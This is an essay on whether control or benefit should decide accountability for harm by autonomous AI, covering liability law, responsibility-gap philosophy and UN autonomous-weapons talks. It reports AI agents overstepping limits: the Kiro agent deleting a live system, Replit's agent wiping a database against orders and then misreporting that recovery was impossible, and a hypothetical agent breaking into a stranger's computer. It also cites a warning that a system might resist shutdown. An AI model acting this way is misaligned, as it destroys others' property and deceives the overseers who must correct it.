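# Control or Profit as the Basis of Accountability for Autonomous AI

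## Who answers when an autonomous system does harm

An autonomous AI system acts without a person approving each step. Examples include self-driving cars, weapons that select their own targets, and software agents that place orders, move money or change files. Such a system usually has a developer, the organisation that builds or trains it, and a deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own activity. Many deployers also employ a supervisor to watch the system and step in. When the system does harm, the person who could have stopped it often works for the organisation that gains from running it, or has no tie to that organisation. Lawyers, regulators and diplomats disagree about which of these parties should answer for the damage.

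Being accountable for an outcome means having to explain it and bear its consequences. Those consequences may be blame, punishment or payment, and they can fall on different people. If a delivery driver knocks down a cyclist while reading a text message, the cyclist's family blames the driver, and a criminal court may fine the driver or ban them from driving. The driver's employer or its insurer will probably pay the compensation. People also separate blame from payment when machines do harm. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier survey whose respondents held both developers and users responsible for such harm but expected developers to pay more.

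Fault taken off an AI system does not automatically pass to the company that deployed it. Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in short cases about generative AI and to divide the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. About 36% put some of the fault on the system. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide it again. Blame moved to the victim or the user in 27% to 73% of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI. The range is wide because the result depends on how one counts the movement, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

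A machine is also a poor target in practice. Engineers can retrain a model, cut its permissions or shut it down, but it has no career to protect and no fear of prison, as DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*. The consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben reserves the word "accountability" for consequences that affect an individual's own future and calls the pressure on organisations "liability". In disputes about compensation, the word is commonly used more broadly, so that a firm that has to pay is also accountable.

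### Liability after the harm, and rules before it

Negligence is liability for harm that results from failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading a message is negligent. Lawfare, an American legal publication, summarizes negligence as "undue carelessness" and applies it to both the makers of AI systems, who can be careless in designing, testing or maintaining them, and the users, who can be careless in relying on them.

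Under strict liability, a party pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. In many legal systems, a manufacturer whose faulty kettle burns a customer owes compensation even if its factory checks were sound. The customer has to show that the kettle was faulty and that it burned them, but not that anyone at the factory was careless.

Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that someone else commits. A delivery company pays for its driver's carelessness even if it trained the driver well and banned phones in the cab. The rule applies only when someone has committed a wrong. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers that publishes non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology, finished its statement on AI harm in July 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI tool,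 because the tool is not a person and so cannot commit a wrong. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses the tool. And a hospital or employer with a duty it cannot delegate, such as the duty to treat patients safely, is likely to be liable when an AI causes harm that the duty required it to guard against, even if the organisation took care in deciding to allow the AI.

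The analogy between an AI agent and an employee is therefore weaker than it looks. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) lists dog owners alongside employers as examples of vicarious liability. But neither a dog nor a software agent is a legal person. On the taskforce's reasoning, an owner who has to pay for a bite without having been careless is strictly liable, and a rule that made deployers pay for harm caused by their agents, even when the deployers were not at fault, would also have to be strict liability.

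All of this applies after harm occurs, but other rules apply beforehand, whether or not anyone is ever hurt. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy* illustrates the difference with driving. Drivers must obey speed limits and have working headlights, yet a driver who meets every such obligation can still be negligent. The European Union's AI Act also sets obligations in advance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) summarises Article 26 as requiring an organisation that uses a high-risk system to follow the developer's instructions, maintain competent human oversight, check its input data, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend the system if risks emerge. Most of these are duties of care, so the organisation guarantees that monitoring exists but not that no harm will follow. It can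 break the rules without hurting anyone, or follow them and still hurt someone badly, so even a regime with detailed advance rules needs to settle who pays for harm.

### The control test and the benefit test

Two simple, competing rules determine who is accountable when an autonomous system does harm. Under the control test, whoever can direct, limit or stop the system is accountable. Under the benefit test, whoever runs the system for their own advantage is accountable, even if they make no accounting profit. A charity that uses an agent to schedule food deliveries would be accountable under the benefit test, since the agent serves the charity's purposes and spares it work.

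Custers and colleagues find three grounds for responsibility in existing law and moral argument: fault, the ability to prevent harm, and benefit. Fault and prevention both belong with the control test, because each depends on what a party could have done differently. According to Custers and colleagues, legislation seldom treats benefit as a separate ground, although they think it partly explains strict liability. Benefit is also the basis of a developed theory, enterprise liability, under which an enterprise should pay for the accidents characteristic of the activity it gains from. Custers and colleagues expect benefit to matter more as systems become more autonomous and fewer people can prevent the harm.

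They also maintain that all three grounds presuppose some control or influence, which is a good reason not to treat the tests as complete opposites. Many people gain from an activity they have no say in. Shoppers, for example, gain from cheap delivery, but nobody proposes holding them liable when a delivery robot hits someone. The word "runs" in the benefit test excludes them, because a party has to choose to operate the system, and that choice is itself a small amount of control. The test drops the further requirement that the party could have steered or stopped the particular act that caused the harm.

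For ordinary tools, the tests of control and profit nearly always give the same result. A baker sets the oven's temperature, can switch the oven off, and sells the bread. If the oven sets fire to the shop next door, the baker is the person who both controls it and profits from it. According to Reed and colleagues, regulation likewise assumes that people who use a technology control it and so can answer for it.

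Autonomy loosens the link between what people set up and what the system then does. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) compares a vending machine with a spam filter. The vending machine's maker specified that a coin and a button produce a drink, whereas a trained spam filter derives its sorting rules from examples, and neither its makers nor its users wholly fix its behaviour in advance. Agents loosen the link further. Reed and colleagues distinguish the goal, which the human user sets, from the means, which the agent works out for itself and may revise as it goes, sometimes by recruiting other agents.

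When an autonomous system does harm, control over it is divided among several parties. The developer shaped the model's general behaviour months earlier, the deployer chose its tools and passwords, and a supervisor may have a stop button, but none of them chose the particular action that caused the harm. The gain is not divided in the same way, because the deployer still gets the work done.

The importance of autonomy can be overstated. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, object that calling a failure "autonomous behaviour" draws attention away from the people who designed the training, granted the permissions and authorised the deployment. Herbosch thinks AI mostly resembles traditional products, so compensation law needs adjustment more than replacement. Both objections seem right, within limits. Autonomy weakens control over individual acts much more than it weakens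 control over whether, where and with what powers a system runs.

### Four combinations of control and benefit

Under any regime, accountability is easiest to assign when one party both controls the system and profits from it. Amazon built the coding agent Kiro and used it on its own cloud service. In December 2025, by Medsker and Virmani's account, the agent was supposed to fix a defect in a billing tool but instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon made the agent, decided what it could access and stood to gain from its work, so it is accountable under both tests. The company nonetheless blamed "user error", saying an engineer's permissions had been too broad.

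A paid safety driver, who sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car and brakes when the software makes a mistake, has control without benefit. The driver earns a wage, but the company runs the car for its own advantage. The control test applies to both the driver, who can stop the car, and the company, which wrote the software and can ground the fleet. The test provides no way to choose between them.

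A firm that rents an agent it cannot inspect benefits from the savings but has little control over the agent. The developer may keep the model's workings and known weaknesses confidential. Reed and colleagues add that an agent from outside can have a different tolerance for risk from the firm's, and that the difference is hard to spot or correct. A pure example of benefit without control is hard to find, and this firm does have some control because it chose the agent and can cancel the contract. However, it cannot tell in advance which actions the agent will take, or reliably learn afterwards why it took them.

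Finally, there may be nobody who controls the system or profits from it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an agent that keeps operating after its owner has died, and others whose control someone has hidden behind anonymous shell companies or spread across a decentralised network. It proposes that the law could sanction the agent itself. Sanctions might secure payment if the agent held money a court could seize, but they seem doubtful as a deterrent, and DeBardeleben warns that a system built to care about its own survival might hide its defects or resist shutdown. Courts have mostly not faced the problem. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports that they have so far held the corporations that develop and deploy AI responsible for its harms.

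### The ordering agent

Most disputes fall between these clear positions, as a hypothetical case shows. A logistics firm uses software agents, running on a model licensed from a developer, to order supplies and book transport overnight. One supervisor watches forty of them. While trying to clear a failed order, an agent gets into the computer system of a business that has no dealings with the firm or the developer, and destroys its records. Nobody told the agent to do this. The business loses $10 million.

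| Party | What it controls | What it knows | What it gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and built-in safeguards; it can update or withdraw the model | The model's general weaknesses, but little about this firm's use of it | Licence fees |
| Logistics firm | Which tools and accounts the agents can reach, how many each supervisor watches, and whether they run at all | How it uses the agents, but little about the model's weaknesses | Cheaper ordering, day and night |
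| Night supervisor | A stop button for each agent | Whatever the screen shows at that moment | A wage |
| The business that lost its records | Nothing | Nothing; it did not know the agent existed | Nothing |

The supervisor has little control, because forty agents get an average of only twelve minutes of attention each over an eight-hour shift. The ratio is realistic. Waymo's *Advice, not control*, a description of how the American robotaxi company uses remote staff, reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The comparison is loose, because not every car is on the road at once and Waymo's assistants advise the cars rather than drive them. It is also unclear how much such staff do. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven companies answered a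 US senator's questions on the subject, but none disclosed how often its remote assistants step in.

Medsker and Virmani describe a real case from 2025 in which a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a database covering more than 1,200 executives while its user, Jason Lemkin, had forbidden changes. The agent then told him, wrongly, that he could not recover the data. Lemkin had chosen to try the product, whereas the business in the invented case had made no such choice, could not have written protections into a contract, and had no way to watch or stop the agent.

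Under the control test, three parties could be held responsible for the $10 million: the supervisor, who could have stopped the agent; the firm, which set the scope of its actions; and the developer, which shaped the model. The benefit test points first to the logistics firm, because it runs the agents for its own advantage. The developer's position is less clear, because it earns fees from every night the agents work but does not do the ordering. Supporters of the benefit test can reasonably disagree about whether selling a system counts as running it.

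### Knowledge and control in the same party

According to Reed and colleagues, the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor hold that coherent accountability requires the responsible party to have knowledge as well as the ability to control, at the same time. This condition is very hard to meet at the moment of deletion. The developer knew something about how its model fails but nothing about the order, while the firm knew about the order but not how the model fails. The supervisor had a button but perhaps no warning. The result would be a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human meets the usual conditions of responsibility.

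Fraser and Suzor's *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025) argues for treating an AI hazard as a set of technical and organisational conditions, not as a single aberrant output with a single technical cause. In a newspaper piece, *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability*, Fraser concedes that nobody controls an AI's outputs the way a carmaker controls an airbag, but says people often do control the dangerous arrangements around the AI. His example is companion chatbots that companies marketed to people with mental illness and made available to children, where the danger was foreseeable without predicting any particular sentence.

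On this reading, the logistics firm looks much more accountable. It could not have predicted the deletion, but it knew that one person was watching forty agents and which accounts the agents could reach, and it could have changed both. The developer may also meet the condition if it knew that its model tends to work around obstacles and sold it for unattended use anyway. Accountability therefore depends largely on whether a court looks at the deletion itself or at the arrangement that made it possible.

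Even then, requiring knowledge is more persuasive for blame and punishment than for payment. Few people find it incoherent that the kettle manufacturer pays for a flaw it did not know about. Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, accept that no single party in the chain has the whole picture, and they object to placing the full burden on any one of them. They would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, and bring in developers and others according to what each contributed, knew and could have prevented. They also describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the fault lay in a poorly understood model. The Dutch data protection authority rejected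 this argument on the grounds that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it.

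## Control as a condition of responsibility

Most people accept in everyday life that people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee. The Dutch tax authority relied on this principle when it argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. A driver who hits a parked car during a first, unexpected heart attack deserves no blame, but a driver who faints and crashes after a doctor warned of fainting fits does, because that driver knew of the danger and could have taken the bus. Philosophers divide this control principle into a control condition and an epistemic condition, which requires that the person knew, or should have known, what might happen.

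The principle that responsibility requires control is the moral basis of the control test. It also creates a difficulty for the test, because a machine might do harm that nobody could control or foresee.

### Matthias's argument from learning machines

Andreas Matthias named this difficulty in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts with ordinary machines. A user who follows the manual is responsible for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. In his view, the manufacturer transfers control to the user by describing in the manual what the machine will do. A person who burns down their own house with a working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its maker is responsible.

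Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. His argument has five premises:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. The programmer of a learning machine lacks that control. Someone who writes a conventional program can inspect and correct every line, whereas someone who trains a neural network can only test it and infer what it has learned.
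3. A machine that learns while in use has to make mistakes, because it learns by trial and error. Its surroundings also shape its behaviour, and the programmer does not control those.
4. The operator often lacks control as well, because the machine has better information or acts too fast for a person to supervise it.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simple programs that people can fully check cannot do the same work.

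It follows that learning machines will do harm for which nobody is justly responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, and a lot of money is lost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the minimum, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory.

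The third premise fits many current agents only loosely, since they run on models that developers finished training before release. Their behaviour can still shift as changes build up through their interactions, for which Reed and colleagues cite the term "runtime behavioural drift". The fifth premise is weaker. Society may need learning machines in general, but a logistics firm does not need to leave forty agents ordering supplies overnight with one person watching. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but sets this aside as a different point, though a court could treat it as the main one.

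Matthias also treats moral responsibility and legal liability together, although one of his own examples separates them. He says that if a technician on Earth loses a remotely steered Mars vehicle in a sandstorm, nobody is responsible, but society still shares the cost through means such as taxes and insurance.

### Sparrow's three candidates

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) reached a similar conclusion about war by ruling out one candidate for responsibility after another. Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has not malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who should face one when an AI does it.

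The programmer of an autonomous weapon is responsible if the design was negligent. But if the makers warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk. The more a weapon chooses for itself, the less its choices have to do with the people who built it. Sparrow compares blaming those people to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

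Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, as they do with artillery. An officer who orders a barrage knows that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable. He thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence but don't determine what it does, so punishing the officer would be unfair.

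Sparrow holds that a machine can be punished only if it can suffer, and only if we would owe it something for that suffering if it turned out to be innocent. He doubts that any machine will meet this condition. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* proposes sanctioning AI agents directly and cites maritime law, under which a court can seize and sell a ship to satisfy a claim although nobody thinks the ship is conscious. Treating a software agent this way would not be punishment in Sparrow's sense.

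Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their officers to control them but are too immature to bear responsibility themselves. He believes a war can be just only if someone is responsible for each death in it, because this is the minimum respect owed to the enemy. He concludes that using a weapon is wrong if no one can be responsible for the deaths it causes.

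The argument depends on excluding the commander, which is its weakest step. Sparrow grants that unpredictability is not enough, so he needs a stronger sense in which the machine could have chosen otherwise, and he admits that this sense remains "somewhat mysterious". The ordering example does not require this stronger sense. The agent was trying to clear a failed order, as the firm had set it to do, so by Sparrow's own reasoning the firm resembles the officer who ordered the barrage. His conclusion is also about whether armies may use a weapon at all, and it would be strange to infer from it that the victims of a weapon nobody should have used are owed nothing.

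### Tracking and tracing

Another response is to ask what sort of control would prevent a responsibility gap. "Meaningful human control" became a common demand in the international talks on autonomous weapons before anyone had a detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) supplied one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, and it is now the main philosophical account.

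This account of control is adapted from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if they had "guidance control" over it. First, the process that led to the action must respond to reasons, meaning that in a fairly wide range of circumstances, a strong reason to act differently would have made the person do so. Someone with agoraphobia so severe that they cannot go into the street to help a stranger fails this requirement, because they see the reason to help but cannot act on it. Second, the process must be the person's own, meaning that they accept that they affect the world through it and that others may react to them accordingly. Someone acting under brainwashing fails this requirement. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin meets it, and cannot shift responsibility to the coin.

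Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control is about the workings of a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to cases where a machine is part of how people act, and they make each part of guidance control a condition on the whole system of people and machines.

Their tracking condition requires the system to respond reliably to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. They borrow the test for reliability from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, so the system must be such that if the facts or the reasons had been different, it would have behaved differently to match. They illustrate the condition with an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it classified as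 a wolf.

A person can have meaningful human control over a weapon even if their reasons for using it are bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has this control, and is culpable because of it.

The tracing condition requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one of the people who design or use it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, its possible effects, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They need not be watching when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

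Tracing requires the same person to understand both what a system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group meets both requirements, which leaves a responsibility gap.

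In the ordering example, the firm wanted its supplies ordered without damage to strangers. To check for tracking, one would ask what the agent would have done if the computer had belonged to the firm, or if the records had been worthless test data. If it would have deleted the files in those cases too, it was not responding to the most important fact, that the records belonged to someone else. One incident does not prove that tracking failed, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only sufficient responsiveness and leave open how much that is. The firm could improve tracking without improving the agent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists, and the firm could likewise block its agents from all computers except those of approved suppliers.

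Tracing could easily fail here, as it does with the programmers and commanders. Suppose the developer's engineers know that the model tends to work around obstacles but assume that customers will answer for how they use it. The firm's operations manager is aware of being responsible for the agents but believes they can only place orders. If the developer had clearly warned the manager, and the manager had run the agents unattended anyway, the deletion would trace back to the manager's decision.

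If tracing decided who is accountable, a firm in which nobody understood the agents would have nobody to hold to account. The words "in a position to understand" reduce this problem, because they cover a manager who could have read the warning and did not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also intend both conditions mainly as requirements for designers and organisations to meet before anyone is hurt. They observe that some forms of legal responsibility, including strict liability, need only a simple causal kind of control, while criminal responsibility usually needs knowledge, intention and opportunity. A firm that fails both conditions could therefore still be liable. The account is also imprecise as a design standard. Calvert (2025) finds that meaningful human control still lacks explicit enough guidelines for applying it.

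### Is the decision to deploy enough?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, accepts that responsibility requires control and argues that the commander has it. On his account, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations and it would not come about without that order. A commander who sends a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets controls whether it flies, and so whether anyone is exposed to the risk of attack, but not whether it bombs one particular group of people.

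Two of Himmelreich's comparisons make this plausible. In the first, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer has no control over which captive dies but is obviously responsible. In the second, the head of a mountain rescue team orders a dangerous rescue, and both the climber and a ranger die. The decision may have been good, but the team's head still has to explain it. Himmelreich concludes that a commander can be answerable for the risk without being to blame.

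The argument also applies to the logistics firm, because it decides every night to run its agents. How much the firm should have foreseen is less clear. Himmelreich considers it enough that anyone can foresee mistakes, since no soldier or machine is perfect. But Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's proposal that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. Both could be right, since the firm could foresee that its agents would sometimes go wrong, but perhaps not that one would get into a stranger's computer and wipe it. The outcome of a negligence claim may depend on how specific the foresight has to be.

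Others assign responsibility within the organisation that uses the machine. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can determine who is responsible for what an autonomous weapon does. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for it in advance. Consent partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the officer. The business equivalent is a contract in which a firm promises to pay for whatever its agents do. But a firm that expects trouble has good reason not to sign one, and a stranger whose records are at risk has no part in the negotiation and so cannot ask for one.

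Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that AI has created a responsibility gap. He disagrees both with pessimists who want a moratorium on AI systems and with optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume that the technology has created one. His view has some merit, since bureaucracies and companies, as Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci have since pointed out, were causing harm that no individual could fairly be blamed for long before machines could learn. But if organizations are the real source of the problem, the victims of an AI system may still face a gap, whatever it is called.

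### Four gaps, and a missing fifth

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think much of the disagreement comes from using one word for several problems. They distinguish four gaps, two of which have "accountability" in their names. They use that word only for the duty to explain oneself, not for payment.

| Gap | What is missing | In the ordering example |
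|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone involved has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain their reasons and actions to others | The manager cannot tell the business why the agent deleted its records |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions to citizens | Does not arise for a private firm, but did for the Dutch tax authority |
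| Active responsibility | People who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | Nobody at the firm asks which computers the agents can reach |

They read Matthias as writing about culpability. Their list does not include payment, although they expect a culpability gap to make victims less likely to receive compensation. A culpability gap has that effect only where the law makes payment depend on fault. If everyone has a good excuse, the business gets nothing under negligence law but could still recover under strict liability.

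Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also warn against the opposite error, which they call "legal solutionism", of assuming that rewriting the liability rules solves the whole problem. The business might receive its $10 million and still have no explanation, and the firm's staff might go on assuming that someone else was responsible for the agents' permissions.

### Two firms and one accident

Some objections to making firms pay for outcomes remain even when payment is separated from blame. Suppose two logistics firms rent the same agent, give it the same permissions and assign one supervisor to every forty copies. At each firm, an order fails and an agent responds by trying to break into a stranger's computer. The first firm's agent succeeds and destroys $10 million worth of records. The second firm's agent gives up because the stranger happens to have a better password.

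The philosopher Thomas Nagel made this kind of case famous as the problem of moral luck. People judge a drunk driver who swerves on to the pavement and kills a pedestrian far more harshly than one who swerves on to an empty pavement, although both were equally drunk and reckless. Most people let luck affect how they judge someone, even though they believe it should not. Nagel thought that both the belief and the practice were hard to give up.

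The control principle implies that the two firms are equally responsible. They chose the same agent and took the same care, and neither controlled a stranger's password. Yet if the law makes firms pay for outcomes, the first owes $10 million and the second owes nothing.

This objection is usually raised against strict liability, but it applies to negligence as well. If both firms had been equally careless, only the first would have had to pay, because courts do not award compensation for carelessness that harms nobody. Anyone who rejects strict liability because it makes firms pay for bad luck would have to reject much of ordinary accident law for the same reason.

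A system that followed the control principle strictly would charge firms for the risks they take. If each firm has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $10 million loss, each should pay $10,000 a year, and a thousand such firms would cover one such loss in an average year. Insurance comes close to this when firms with the same risk pay the same premium. Fines for breaking safety rules set in advance also fit the principle. But setting the right charge requires knowing the odds, and with a new kind of agent, the first serious accident may provide the best evidence of them.

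Himmelreich presents three claims that cannot all be true: the commander does not control the particular harm, responsibility requires control, and the commander is responsible for the particular harm. He rejects the last one. In his view, the commander is responsible for taking the risk, however things turn out, so the two firms would be equally responsible. People who accept moral luck instead reject the claim that responsibility requires control.

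Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, shows how luck might change what people owe without changing how much blame they deserve. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. A second, equally careful driver gets home without incident. Neither deserves blame, but the first would be callous to dismiss the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener argues that the first driver owes the family an explanation and perhaps an apology, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. Kiener draws partly on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow or make it up to them another way.

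When applied to AI, this view leads to what Kiener calls an abundance of responsibility, because engineers, testers and users may all have helped cause a harm they had a duty to guard against. Kiener does not extend the view to compensation, and he accepts that a person who took due care can still escape liability. On his account, the first firm would owe the business an honest explanation, while the second firm would not owe one to anyone. A claim to the $10 million would need a further argument.

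The business that lost its records had no control over the agent either. Unless the first firm, an insurer, or a public fund pays, the business bears the whole loss, and its luck is at least as bad as the firm's. A defender of the control principle can reply that courts need a positive reason to move a loss from one party to another, and that bad luck is not one. That reply has some force, but the reason does not have to be control. The legal scholar Gregory Keating, for example, looks for it in who gains from the activity.

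## Meaningful human control in the talks on autonomous weapons

Control has remained the usual basis for accountability in the debate about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets on their own. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. They have argued mostly about how much control a person should keep. Members add a separate protocol to the CCW for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 protocol that banned blinding lasers before any army had used them.

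The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a small British campaign group named after a treaty article that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. In 2013 the group called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, meaning that the people planning an attack should have adequate information about the target and its surroundings, that a person should take a positive step to start the attack, and that those people should be accountable for the result. Since this definition already includes accountability, using it to decide who is accountable is partly circular.

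Diplomats took up the phrase "meaningful human control" in May 2014, at the first informal meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). According to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW's members set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, and it has reconvened every year since. The group works by consensus, so any member can block a text. In 2019 it agreed that accountability cannot be transferred to machines and that armed forces should use autonomous weapons within a responsible chain of human command, but it did not adopt the phrase "meaningful human control".

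### The competing wordings

The United States prefers a formula from a 2012 Pentagon directive, which the department kept in its 2023 revision. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American diplomats have explained that a person can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting. A ship's defensive gun has only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the crew exercises its judgement when it decides to switch the gun to automatic. The formula suits weapons that navies have used for decades, but it gives outsiders little basis for calling any particular level inappropriate.

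Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and to restrict all others. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, the ICRC (2026) again recommended banning systems designed or used to target humans directly. It would limit the rest to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. A pickup truck would not qualify, because it becomes a military objective only when fighters use it. In 2021 the ICRC also called for limits on the area, duration and scale of use, a ban on use where civilians are present, and human supervisors able to intervene and switch the weapon off.

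The expert group adopted its own text on 4 September 2026. Earlier drafts had used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which combined the American term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control". Delegates were still arguing about the phrase's meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). In the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026) reports that wording on human control and protection was dropped after three years of talks.

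日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the measures that remain. States should use the weapons under responsible human command and set appropriate limits on the scale of an operation, the types of target, the duration and the area. They should also be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible, and guard against biased data and operators who trust the machine too much.

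| Wording | What people control | Final decision to strike | Who has control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, "meaningful human control" | Each individual attack, with adequate information about its context | A person must start each attack | Operators and attack planners |
| United States, "appropriate levels of human judgment" | How, when, where and why to use force | No separate approval needed | Commanders and operators |
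| ICRC | Target types, area, duration and scale, with power to intervene | Machines may not target people; no separate approval for permitted objects | The weapon's users |
| CCW expert group, September 2026 | Target types, area, duration and scale, "appropriately" limited | No separate approval needed | A responsible human command |

The September text covers most of what the ICRC wants to limit, but it sets no figures and does not ban weapons that target people. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the group had failed to agree on prohibitions and had mostly confirmed general principles. The final version left out a ban on unpredictable weapons, although the ban had wide support. Campaigners still wanted to build on the text. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called it a sufficient foundation for negotiations, and Automated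 Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 governments that already supported negotiating on the basis of the group's work.

The experts' text describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. It excludes cases where the person planning or carrying out an attack decides on the specific target and when to engage it.

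The description may be too wide to show who should exercise control. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, required the components to be "functionally integrated", but the final version requires only that they operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that in a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. It may then be impossible to say in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon, and the people running a sensor might not know they are part of an attack. The ICRC considered the description in the July draft workable and asked states not to narrow it.

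### Why a person should be in control

Supporters of human control appeal to the laws of war, human dignity and accountability. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, sets out all three arguments.

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm outweighs the military advantage. Human Rights Watch doubted that a machine could reliably do either. Telling a fighter from a frightened civilian may depend on reading tone of voice or body language, and weighing lives against military advantage takes the judgement of a reasonable commander. This objection is partly a prediction about technology, so better machines could weaken it. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has argued that autonomous weapons could comply with the law better than soldiers, who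 get angry, tired and attached to their first impressions.

The argument from dignity does not depend on how accurate a weapon is. Human Rights Watch holds that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what its loss means, so letting it decide to kill someone violates that person's dignity even if a soldier could lawfully have shot them. An artillery shell does not understand the value of a life either, so the argument has to rest on who makes the decision to kill. It gives little reason to oppose a machine that shoots down missiles, and it supports the ICRC's proposed ban on using autonomous weapons to target people better than it supports a general rule about autonomy.

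Accountability requires that some person knew enough, and was able to do enough, for a court to hold them responsible. This is a different kind of control from limits on where and for how long a weapon can operate, which might satisfy the laws of war, or a human decision about each killing, which might satisfy dignity.

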